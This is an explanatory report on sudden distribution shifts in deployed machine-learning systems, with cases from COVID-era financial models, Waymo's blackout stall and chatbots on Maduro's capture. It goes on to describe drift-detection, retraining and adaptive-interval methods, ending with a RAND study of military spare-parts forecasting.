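The average fell by 2.6. The new age mix raises it by 1.8 if swapped in before the new activity levels and by 0.9 if swapped in after them, a mean effect of 1.35. The new activity levels lower it by 3.5 if swapped in first and by 4.4 if swapped in second, a mean effect of −3.95. These mean effects are called Shapley values, and they add up to the total change (1.35 − 3.95 = −2.6). The influx of young customers partly offset the effect of the fall in activity.

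The calculation locates the change but not its cause. Recorded activity could have halved because half the log files failed to load or because customers used the app less. The company therefore checks the pipeline next, then outside causes such as the quality of its service. If an outage on the map explains the fall, staff can decide whether the change is temporary or calls for retraining.

The map is unlikely to include a surprise event. Leest and colleagues allow for this with an outcome called "cannot determine", which covers unrecorded outside events and faults that the checks missed. The map could still save time in an emergency by helping to rule out most internal causes, but people would have to identify the event themselves.

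Nobody has yet shown that the method works in practice. Leest and colleagues list simulated tests and case studies in real companies as future work. The method also requires records that connect source data to final decisions, but participants in five of the seven focus groups lacked even a systematic overview of their own systems.

### Two surveys of financial firms

The financial data company Refinitiv surveyed a much larger group, holding 423 telephone interviews with executives and data specialists at financial firms between 29 June and 14 August 2020, as Chatterjee reported for Reuters. Of the firms, 12% had declared their models obsolete and 15% were building new ones. Basar (2020), in *COVID-19 Increases Investment In AI/ML*, identifies the source as Refinitiv's report *The Rise Of The Data Scientist* and adds that the pandemic had harmed "72% of firms' models" in the second quarter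 of 2020.

That phrase could refer to a share of models or a share of firms. Refinitiv's own summary, published in FinTech Intel's *New Refinitiv research reveals machine learning is maturing in finance* (2020), is equally ambiguous, while Chatterjee reads the 72% as a share of investors. Refinitiv interviewed individuals, so the figure is most likely the share who said their firm's models had suffered. It doesn't measure how many models each firm had or how many of them failed.

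The smaller figures are more informative because declaring a model obsolete is a definite decision, whereas a negative impact could be anything from a bad week to a complete failure. If all three percentages have the same base, the 12% and the 15% together cover at most 27% of respondents, so at least 45% reported harm to models that their firms were neither writing off nor replacing.

Refinitiv, which sells data sets, attributed the trouble to a "lack of agility to quickly adapt and include new data sets". It has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation may still be right, since adding mobility data improved electricity forecasts that spring.

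The Bank of England ran a smaller survey with better coverage. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. In August 2020 the Bank asked them what "issues (opportunities and challenges)" their existing machine-learning and data-science applications had encountered as a result of Covid-19. Model performance was one item on a list, and the possible answers ranged from a large negative to a large positive impact. Around 35% of the banks (about nine) reported a negative impact on performance.

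A large bank runs many models and might have given a negative answer because of trouble with only one. Bholat and colleagues caution that the figures don't measure the financial effect of the harm, or its extent beyond "small" or "large". They think the likely cause was major economic change, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments), but the survey didn't ask about causes.

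August 2020 was also early to judge credit models. Borrowers with permission to skip payments don't count as defaulters, so the banks couldn't yet check many of their predictions. Some may have reported no harm only because they didn't know which borrowers would default. The Bank of England called for more continuous monitoring in a follow-up post, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). That would help more with fraud than with loans, because banks often learn quickly whether a transaction was fraudulent.

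Half of the banks said the pandemic had made machine learning and data science more important to their future operations, and none said it had made them less important.

The two surveys differ too much for the 72% and the 35% to show that investment models failed twice as often as models in banks. Refinitiv spoke to individuals about models for financial markets, while the Bank of England asked whole institutions about models for everything from customer service to money laundering. The banks were also answering their own supervisors, which may have made some reluctant to report serious problems.

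### Robotaxis in a power cut

A case report can show the order in which things went wrong, which a survey percentage can't, but not how often such failures happen.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

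Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights by programming its cars to treat each one as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Human drivers must follow the same rule. A car may first request a "confirmation check" from Waymo's staff that its planned action is safe. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" (quoted in IoT Insider).

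Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday but sent a spike of requests for confirmation. The requests backed up, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested. Police had to direct traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

A team that normally has plenty of spare capacity can still fall behind quickly if enough cars send requests at once. Waymo hasn't given its real figures in this account, but suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. If a blackout raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by 5 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach the front.

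According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That may be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

This was mainly a covariate shift, because dark signals had become far more common but the correct response to each was largely the same as before. The weak point was the fallback, which relied on people who could help only a limited number of cars at a time. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed the problem.

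During the blackout, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It later announced a software update for the whole fleet, which Smart Cities Dive describes as giving the cars more context about regional power cuts. O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* that the update is meant to let the cars cross dark traffic signals "more decisively".

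Like a lockdown flag added after the first lockdown, the update should help when the same kind of event happens again. If the cars request fewer confirmations, the queue will be shorter, but a person will also check fewer crossings while traffic is unusually disorderly. An earthquake or a flood could cause a similar spike in requests for other reasons, and information about power cuts might not help.

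Waymo's account is first-hand but incomplete. The company reports 7,000 crossings but doesn't say how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long they waited, so the figure isn't a success rate. Waymo also has a reason to emphasise outside causes, and eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes its view that the size of the outage and the number of dead lights were the main causes of the gridlock. Much of the later press coverage repeats Waymo's statement, so it adds little independent evidence, but Bloomberg's report from the day after the blackout separately confirms that cars had stopped in the road.

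### Chatbots and the capture of Maduro

A chatbot's language model learns from text collected up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) confirms the date and the announcement. The correct answer to "Has the United States captured Maduro?" changed that day from no to yes, a sudden concept shift.

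That morning, shortly before 9 am Eastern, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's answer, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also answered incorrectly.

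WIRED's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, gives ChatGPT 5.1's training cutoff as 30 September 2024, about 15 months before the invasion. The more advanced ChatGPT 5.2 had a cutoff of 31 August 2025, four months before the invasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended in July 2025, answered correctly because it searched the web. A search could help on the morning of the invasion, when even newer training data would not have covered it.

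Chatbots that can search the web don't do so for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. Automated routing determines when a search is needed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the company's system had classified the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and passed it to a "lower-tier model".

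Perplexity's mistake points to a wider problem with surprise events. A question about an extraordinary event closely resembles one based on a hoax, especially when a system judges plausibility from older data. The router may therefore be least likely to choose a careful search when the model's knowledge is most out of date, though one misrouted question can't show how common this is. A simple precaution would be to search whenever a question concerns something that could have changed since the training cutoff, however unlikely it sounds, but this would make many answers slower and more expensive.

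Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wrote in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had apparently fixed this problem within a couple of hours. He argues that such errors will recur because language models are tied to the time of their training and the tools added to them vary in reliability. Claude's answer shows that an added tool can make up for outdated training, while Perplexity's is consistent with his doubts about the tools. Neither the WIRED test, which put one question to four services, nor Marcus's brief check measured how often chatbots get breaking news wrong.

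Searching also exposes a chatbot to false reports. Pictures supposedly showing Maduro under guard at an airfield spread online after the announcement, although the US government had released no official images of him in custody. EBU Spotlight used a watermark detector to confirm that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. A chatbot searching for the news could therefore have found a true report of the capture illustrated with a fake photograph.

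## Tested methods for detecting and handling a sudden shift

After a sudden shift, an operator has to notice the change, adapt the model, and decide how far to trust its predictions in the meantime. Nearly all the methods for these tasks use the model's recent inputs or errors, so they can shorten the period of bad predictions but can't prevent the first bad prediction.

### Adding up recent errors

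Lorden's version of CUSUM requires the distribution after the change, which nobody has for a surprise event. Operators can instead run the procedure on the model's own errors:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the absolute error on day t and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The score S starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. A common choice for k is halfway between the usual average error and the smallest average error worth reporting. In the demand example, where daily demand varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, ordinary errors average about 8. If an average error of 22 is worth reporting, k is 15. With h = 40, eight days might look like this:

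| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 6 | 18 | 9 | 12 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 35 |
| Score | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 38 | 58 |

The errors rise on day 5, and the alarm goes off on day 8. The error of 18 on day 2 has no lasting effect because the smaller error on day 3 brings the score back to zero.

In a first lockdown, an error of 90 would raise the score to 75 and set off the alarm on the first day, but so would a one-day blackout or a typing mistake in the sales records. An operator can guard against this by counting every error above 35 as 35. No single day can then add more than 20 to the score, so it takes at least two bad days to set off the alarm, which delays it by one day in a real lockdown.

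ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", compares older results with newer ones and adjusts how far back it looks. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

it reports a change and drops the older part. The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ cases, n is their sum, and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer.

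Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of its last 1,000 cases, and δ is 0.05. If the error rate jumps to 60%, ADWIN needs about 24 new cases to detect the change. If the rate rises only to 20%, it needs about 1,600. Cutting the window also leaves the operator with a training set of only post-shift data, but after the jump to 60%, that set has only about 24 cases.

### Comparing with the same week last year

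A detector that monitors demand directly needs a baseline that moves with the seasons, or it will raise a false alarm every autumn. The simplest baseline is the figure from the same week last year, which already includes the seasonal change. Going back exactly 364 days, or 52 weeks, also compares Mondays with Mondays.

Comparing each day's figure with last year's makes the detector slower, because last year's figure varies randomly too. If each figure has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14. By Lorden's formula, the delay in detecting a fall of 10 units then doubles from about 14 days to 28. Comparing with the average of the last five years instead reduces the delay to about 17 days.

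Comparing demand with last year's can mislead if last year was abnormal. If a lockdown cut demand to 10 last year, an ordinary day with demand of 100 looks like a sudden rise of 90. Using the median of several years avoids this, because one abnormal year hardly moves the median. Holidays such as Easter still need their own correction, since they fall in different weeks from year to year.

### When the correct answers arrive late

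Running CUSUM on a model's errors or ADWIN on its wrong answers requires the correct answers. If a model predicts whether borrowers will default within a year, its errors on the first borrowers after a shift are not fully known until a year later. Until then, the detector's score stays low, just as it would if the model were working well.

Operators can monitor the inputs in the meantime. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe free software that compares the distribution of the data from one month to the next. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance,

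√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If injuries fall from 50% of emergency calls to 20%, for example, the distance is 0.27.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied the software to dispatchers' notes from about 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. They found an abrupt change at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its record-storage system. They found another in March 2020 but had not established its source. The wording of the notes also differed regularly between warm and cold months, so a monitor with a fixed baseline would have reported seasonal changes as well.

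Fernández-Narro and colleagues also trained models to predict from the notes whether a call was life-threatening. Accuracy on calls from 2020 was unusually high, whichever years the training data came from. They think this is probably because lockdown reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies, which made the remaining calls easier to classify. A large change in the inputs therefore doesn't necessarily make predictions worse.

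Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronic patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 the live system's monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which an investigation traced to a new testing kit introduced in March. The shift was real, but the blood test was not important enough in the model for it to do much damage. Because the kit's starting date was known, this is one of the few cases where the delay of a live monitor can be estimated, at roughly three months.

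Monitoring several kinds of data together may give a better indication of harm. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Lungren and colleagues (2024) combined statistical tests on several streams of hospital data and tested their system on records from Massachusetts General Hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shifts it detected correlated with changes in the performance of the hospital's imaging models. This correlation is useful if it holds in the next emergency, but the Spanish calls show that a shift can also coincide with better performance.

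### Betting against "no change"

A martingale monitor treats detection as a series of bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bettor's money stays the same on average, so a large gain is evidence of a shift.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents such a monitor for robots that doesn't need labels. It takes one old sample and one new sample, shuffles them, and has a small neural network guess which is newer. If the distribution is the same, no network can do better than chance. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2e/(1 + e), or about 1.46, after each correct guess, and by 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54, after each wrong one. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs.

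The researchers tested the new monitor in a flight simulator, where an aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway. They trained the network on morning and afternoon images, then gave it evening images, one from each run. Over 100 trials, the monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 runs on average. An older martingale method took 161 runs and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new monitor raised two false alarms, which is within the 1% limit.

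The formula also sets a minimum delay of 13 bets, because the stake cannot pass 100 sooner even if every guess is correct. The average of 14.45 is close to that minimum. Thirteen runs is too slow for a single aircraft that leaves the runway on its first run in the dark. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly suits gradual shifts, although a large fleet could collect 13 runs quickly. They also tested it on a laboratory robot that steered towards a docking target, and added a white strip to the target after each attempt. The alarm went off at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

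Nightfall is also an odd example of a shift to warn about, because it happens every day. The 1% limit on false alarms applies only when old and new data come from the same distribution. An operator who doesn't want an alarm every evening has to include data from earlier evenings in the old samples.

### Identifying the kind of shift

Knowing what has changed helps an operator choose a repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran several of these monitors at once on the simulated aircraft. One examined the camera images, and another the aircraft's position and direction relative to the centre of the runway. A deteriorating camera mainly changes the images, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path. Whichever monitor goes off first indicates the probable cause.

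For each cause, they compared the average squared error after different repairs. Before the shift, this error was 0.17.

| Cause | No repair | Retraining with equal weights | Retraining that favours new data | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

Replacing the camera almost eliminated the error when the camera was at fault but barely reduced it at a new airport. Retraining helped in both cases, so it is the safer choice when the cause is uncertain. In a longer simulation, repairs guided by the monitors prevented all crashes, whereas doing every repair on a fixed schedule resulted in an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. The fixed schedule gave a lower average error when maintenance was twice as frequent as the shifts, but some crashes still occurred.

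Hindy and colleagues had chosen both causes in advance and built a monitor for each. They then added a third monitor, for changes in brightness. It went off first in 89% of trials with a brightness change, but in the other 11% the camera monitor went off first, which would have wrongly indicated a camera problem. An unanticipated shift has no monitor of its own, so one of the existing monitors may go off and lead to the wrong repair.

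*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift instead of looking for particular causes. For each new error, its main monitor computes p, the share of errors from before the shift that are larger. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor bets on whether p will be high or low, and each bet multiplies its stake by at most 1.5.

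A covariate shift can change a model's errors even if its estimates are still sound, because some kinds of cases are harder than others. A second monitor therefore examines only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If the reweighted old errors match the new errors, the shift is harmless and no alarm goes off.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
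|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Change | Alarm | Severe covariate shift |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

In tests on three public datasets, the main monitor detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases. This compares with 537 to 803 for an existing method with a similar limit on false alarms, which tracks how often the correct answer falls outside the model's stated range. In an image test, the monitor raised no alarm after a slight change in brightness but did after a severe one, as intended.

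The diagnosis is less reliable when inputs and answers change together, as in a lockdown. Both monitors would report a change, and the diagnosis would be "severe covariate shift". A shop might then look for more examples of its new customers and miss the change in what its existing customers want. The main monitor also needs the correct answer to every case, so delayed labels are a problem for it, as they are for CUSUM.

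### One odd input or a changed distribution

A single strange input can't establish that the distribution has changed, because rare cases occur under any distribution. Hindy and colleagues recommend triggering a fallback immediately for a dangerous anomaly, but retraining only after a shift is confirmed.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to explain what can be unusual about a single input. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which its designers claim it is safe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training data may have too few examples of it. A third sign may be common in the training data and still cause errors because training went badly. The car needs to handle all three safely, but only the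 Chinese sign means the car is somewhere it was not designed to operate.

In San Francisco's power cut, by contrast, Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and only their number was unusual. An operator therefore needs one check on each input and another on how often each kind of input occurs.

### How much old data to keep

After an alarm, the operator has to decide how much old data to use for retraining. A shorter window of data lets the model adapt faster but makes it more sensitive to random variation.

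For a slow change, there is a best compromise. Suppose demand falls by b units a day, varies randomly with standard deviation σ, and the model predicts the average of the last w days. The average lags behind demand by b(w + 1)/2, and its random error has variance σ²/w. The sum of the squared lag and the variance is smallest when

w²(w + 1) = 2σ²/b².

With σ = 10, the best window is about 27 days if demand falls by 0.1 units a day, and 5 or 6 days if it falls by 1 unit a day. When demand falls ten times as fast, the best window is about a fifth as long.

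No fixed window length is right for a sudden shift. If demand falls from 100 to 10, a single day of new data predicts the next day better than a 30-day average, which is still 87 units too high. A week later, an average of seven days of new data predicts better than a single day. The window should therefore shrink to almost nothing at the shift and then grow again, as it does in ADWIN.

This advice suits a model that estimates only one number. A large model can't learn from one day of data, and even eleven weeks weren't enough for many of Chen and colleagues' electricity forecasts. Instacart's ten-day window depended on an unusually large supply of labelled examples. With fewer examples, engineers can keep the old model and adjust a few numbers in it, as Obst and colleagues did with the Kalman filter in France.

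Keeping all the old training data can also work. In the Spanish emergency calls, models trained on all the data up to a given year performed steadily on recent calls, even though the data included the old protocols from 2014. Models trained on 2014 alone did worst. However, the study's cumulative test doesn't include a model trained only on recent years, which might have done better.

### Mixing models and bringing old ones back

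Engineers can also weight models with different windows by their recent errors, much as Bousquet and Warmuth's system weights its predictors. A standard rule sets each model's weight in proportion to exp(−η × total error), where η controls how fast the weights change.

For example, two models of demand might start with equal weights and η = 0.05, one predicting the average of the last 5 days and the other the average of the last 30. When demand falls from 100 to 10, both are off by 90 on the first day, so the weights stay equal. Over the next three days, the 5-day model's errors are smaller by 15, 30 and 45 units, which makes its weight e^(0.05 × 90), or about 90, times the other's. By the fifth day, the combined forecast depends almost entirely on the 5-day model, without an alarm to trigger the change.

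A weighted average of models' forecasts lies between the lowest and the highest of them, so it can't correct an error that all the models share. A model that errs in the opposite direction, such as the French Saturday rule, can be worth including even if it forecasts poorly by itself.

The operator can also store a copy of the model before each retraining. When an alarm goes off, the operator tests all the stored copies on the newest labelled cases and uses the best one. If earlier conditions return, recovery can take as little as one day, as in the demand example above.

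No stored model fits a first lockdown, and a second lockdown may differ from the first. Suppose demand falls from 100 to 10 in the first lockdown but only to 40 in the second. The model saved from the first lockdown is then off by 30, and the normal model is off by 60. The lockdown model is the better starting point for retraining, but its forecasts still need correcting.

### Widening the stated uncertainty

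While the model is adapting, it can at least indicate that its predictions have become less certain. Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a forecast into an interval. If 90% of past errors were below 16 units and the forecast is 100, the 90% interval is 84 to 116. The method works as long as new errors resemble old ones, so it fails after a sudden shift.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every result with the rule

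αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The target α is the share of misses the operator accepts, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. The method uses the setting αₜ on day t, and errₜ is 1 if the correct answer fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ slightly. The step size γ controls how fast αₜ changes.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045. If demand falls from 100 to 10 while the model keeps predicting 100, and past errors had a standard deviation of 10, the first four days are:

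| Day | αₜ | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 84 to 116 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 81 to 119 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.01 | 74 to 126 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Everything | Hit |

The shift is so large that the wider intervals on days 2 and 3 make no difference. On day 4 αₜ is below zero, so the interval covers every possible value. This accurately reflects the method's lack of a useful estimate, but a shop can't use it to order stock.

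Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches α over time, however the data change. After T days, it differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ). With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that is 19/T, which limits the share of misses to 29% over the first 100 days and 11.9% over the first 1,000.

The guarantee covers only the share of misses, so useless intervals can satisfy it. Suppose the model never adapts and the method never adds the new errors to its record. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.005, so αₜ climbs back to zero, where the interval reaches only as far as the largest recorded error. The next forecast misses, αₜ falls to −0.045, and the next nine intervals cover every possible value. This cycle produces exactly the guaranteed nine hits for every miss, but none of the forecasts is useful. The method therefore must be combined with updates to the model or to the record of errors.

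Gibbs and Candès did update both when they tested the method on share prices. They used the previous 1,250 trading days to predict how much each share's price would vary from day to day. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary 90% intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to 90%. The adaptive method also did well for the other 11 companies.

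This was a real surprise event, but the test gives little information about its first days. Gibbs and Candès measured the share of hits over 500 trading days at a time, so ten misses in a row would lower the figure by only about 2 percentage points. They also used γ = 0.005, a tenth of the value in the table. At that setting, the interval covers everything only after 23 misses in a row. A larger γ reacts sooner but makes the intervals less stable in normal times.

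Part of the success came from dividing each error by the model's predicted variation, which widened the intervals on days it predicted would be turbulent. Without this step, the share of outcomes inside the intervals swung much further from 90%.

In a second test, Gibbs and Candès predicted the number of votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 election. They used real vote counts but simulated the reporting order by time zone, since counties further west report later. The share of ordinary intervals that contained the true count dropped sharply at each change of time zone, while the share for adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, again used market data and added counts of COVID-19 cases.

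All these tests supplied the correct answer after every prediction. If the answers arrive 30 days late, αₜ stays at its old value for the first 30 days of a lockdown, and the intervals around the wrong forecasts stay narrow.

### Giving the model a description of the event

People often know about an event before its effects appear in the data. For example, a government may announce on Friday that shops will close on Monday. Adding a lockdown flag to the model doesn't help the first time, because the model has no earlier lockdown to learn from, but operators can use an estimate of the effect from another source.

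Suppose an expert reads the announcement and expects demand to fall by 50 units, with a standard deviation of 20. If demand falls by 90, the error on the first day is 40, instead of 90 without the announcement. The standard way to combine the expert's estimate with that day's sales is to weight each in proportion to 1/variance, which is 1/400 for the expert and 1/100 for the sales. The new estimate of the fall is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 units. From the second day on, the sales figures matter more than the announcement. The announcement is therefore most useful at the start, or for longer if labels are delayed.

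A language model could take the expert's place and turn a written announcement into a forecast, since its training text covers many earlier closures, strikes and storms. This is difficult to test fairly because the event has to be later than the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may have learned the outcome from news reports. Researchers should also try false and irrelevant descriptions, since a forecast that changes just as much in response to those isn't using the information properly. In a real surprise, early reports may be wrong, or a system may reject true ones, as Perplexity did with the capture of Maduro.

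The mobility data that Chen and colleagues used in 2020 are a numerical version of the same idea, but unlike an announcement they can't give advance warning.

### Real events and staged ones

The methods differ in how realistic their tests were.

| Method | Test | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inputs at Clalit | Live system, 2023 | Real |
| Combined monitor of Merkow and colleagues | Hospital data from the pandemic | Real |
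| Martingales of Luo and Hindy | Flight simulator and laboratory robot | Staged |
| Martingales of Prinster and colleagues | Public datasets with altered samples | Staged |
| Adaptive intervals | Share prices through 2008 | Real, on recorded data |
| Adaptive intervals | Election results in order of time zone | Real votes, staged order |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | French electricity, spring 2020 | Real, on recorded data |
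| Shorter training window | Instacart, spring 2020 | Real, no comparison |

Staged tests are better for measuring delay, because the researchers know exactly when the change began and can repeat it hundreds of times. They are worse for testing diagnosis, because the correct cause was always on the list of possible causes and usually only one thing changed. The monitors that identify the kind of shift have been tested only on staged shifts, so their diagnoses deserve less trust in an emergency than a simple alarm.

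The tests on recorded data use real sudden shifts, but the researchers already knew about them. Gibbs and Candès say they chose the four companies in their main chart because ordinary intervals had clearly failed for them.

### Stopping the model

If the model can't adapt quickly enough, the operator can stop relying on it for some or all decisions. The model can abstain on individual cases, such as those far from anything in its training data. The operator can also restrict the model to the conditions it still handles well, or freeze it, which means suspending its automated decisions altogether. All three options require a fallback to handle the decisions the model no longer makes.

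When a sudden shift affects a medical system, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend an urgent review, new decision thresholds or retraining, and restricting or freezing automated use until the system is safe again. For a seasonal shift that keeps reducing accuracy, they recommend adjusting the model and its alarms to the season, or combining models for different seasons. They don't suggest stopping automated use in that case, which makes sense because the effects of the shift are familiar. Their case studies test how well the software describes a shift, but not whether stopping a model protects patients.

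Whether to stop depends on how likely the shift is and how good the fallback is. Suppose the model's average error is 8 units on an ordinary day and 90 after a sudden shift, and a person working by hand is off by 30 in either case. If p is the probability that a shift has occurred, stopping is better when

90p + 8(1 − p) > 30,

which means when p is above about 27%.

A single alarm may be weak evidence of a sudden shift. If a shift begins on one day in 1,000 and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, the probability of a shift after one alarm is only about 9%. A second alarm the next day raises it to about 91%, provided that false alarms on different days are independent. They often aren't, because a broken data feed can cause one every day until somebody repairs it. Checking the news or, in retail, calling the warehouse may provide better evidence than another alarm from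 the same detector.

The fallback also has to work during the event. On the first day of a lockdown, the simple rule "use the same week last year" makes the same error as the model, predicting 100 when demand is 10. The Saturday rule in France did worse than the model it would have replaced. People serving as the fallback can handle only so many cases at once, as the queue of waiting Waymo cars showed.

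Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding on the response before deployment. The plan should specify what the system does immediately after an alarm, how staff assess its impact, and how they correct the problem. A team can write this plan without predicting the event, because the steps can depend on what the monitor reports rather than on the cause. One possible response is to stop the model, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but nobody measured whether patients did better without the alerts.

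## Military studies of shift in spare parts, intrusion detection and target recognition

An air force has to decide in peacetime which spare parts to pack for a war whose date and place nobody knows. The US Air Force gives a deploying unit a readiness spares package, a stock of parts meant to last 30 days without resupply. Packing too many parts wastes money, and packing too few grounds aircraft. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) examined whether machine learning could predict more accurately which parts will fail. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that the Air Force funds to study such problems. Their test case was the A-10C, a ground-attack aircraft.

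### How the Air Force fills a package

The Air Force calculates its packages with the Aircraft Sustainability Model, software that the Logistics Management Institute (LMI) created in the 1970s. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a summary of the RAND study, explains the calculation. The software predicts how many of each part will fail at a base within 30 days. It compares this number with the base's stock to estimate backorders, the requests the base can't fill, and then estimates how many aircraft those backorders will keep from flying. Finally, it ranks possible purchases by how much each would increase the number of available aircraft.

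The failure prediction uses a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k failures as

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the average number of failures in 30 days. If a part fails twice in 30 days on average, the formula gives these results:

| Spares in the package | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of running short | 86% | 59% | 32% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
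| Average number of parts short | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Each extra spare reduces the average shortage by less than the one before. The third reduces it by 0.32, while the first spare of a part that fails less often, 0.5 times in 30 days, reduces that part's average shortage by 0.39. If the two parts cost the same and each failure grounds one aircraft, the spare for the part that fails less often is the better purchase.

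The formula assumes that failures are independent and that their average rate stays constant. Suppose the part averages 0.5 failures in half of all months and 3.5 in the other half. The overall average is still 2, but the probability of running short with four spares is 14%, compared with 5% in the table. The forecast therefore understates the risk of a shortage when the failure rate varies, even if the long-run average is right.

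### Machine learning against the existing forecast

Zhang and colleagues trained several machine-learning models and compared them with the Air Force's software on historical A-10C data. The software predicted failures poorly for many parts. The machine-learning model predicted them better and was therefore much more cost-effective, although the benefit varied by part.

However, updating the existing method with data brought its performance close to that of the machine-learning model. This suggests that much of the improvement came from better estimates of failure rates, not from a more complex algorithm. The Air Force could therefore get most of the benefit without replacing its software.

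LMI had been less successful with machine learning four years earlier. Posadas, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning*, tried a wide range of techniques and found that sparse data limited all of them. A part that fails twice a year provides only ten examples in five years. Zhang and colleagues advise using machine learning only to predict failures, and leaving the existing software to decide which depot sends which parts to which base, because dividing the failures among depots and bases would leave too few in each group to learn from.

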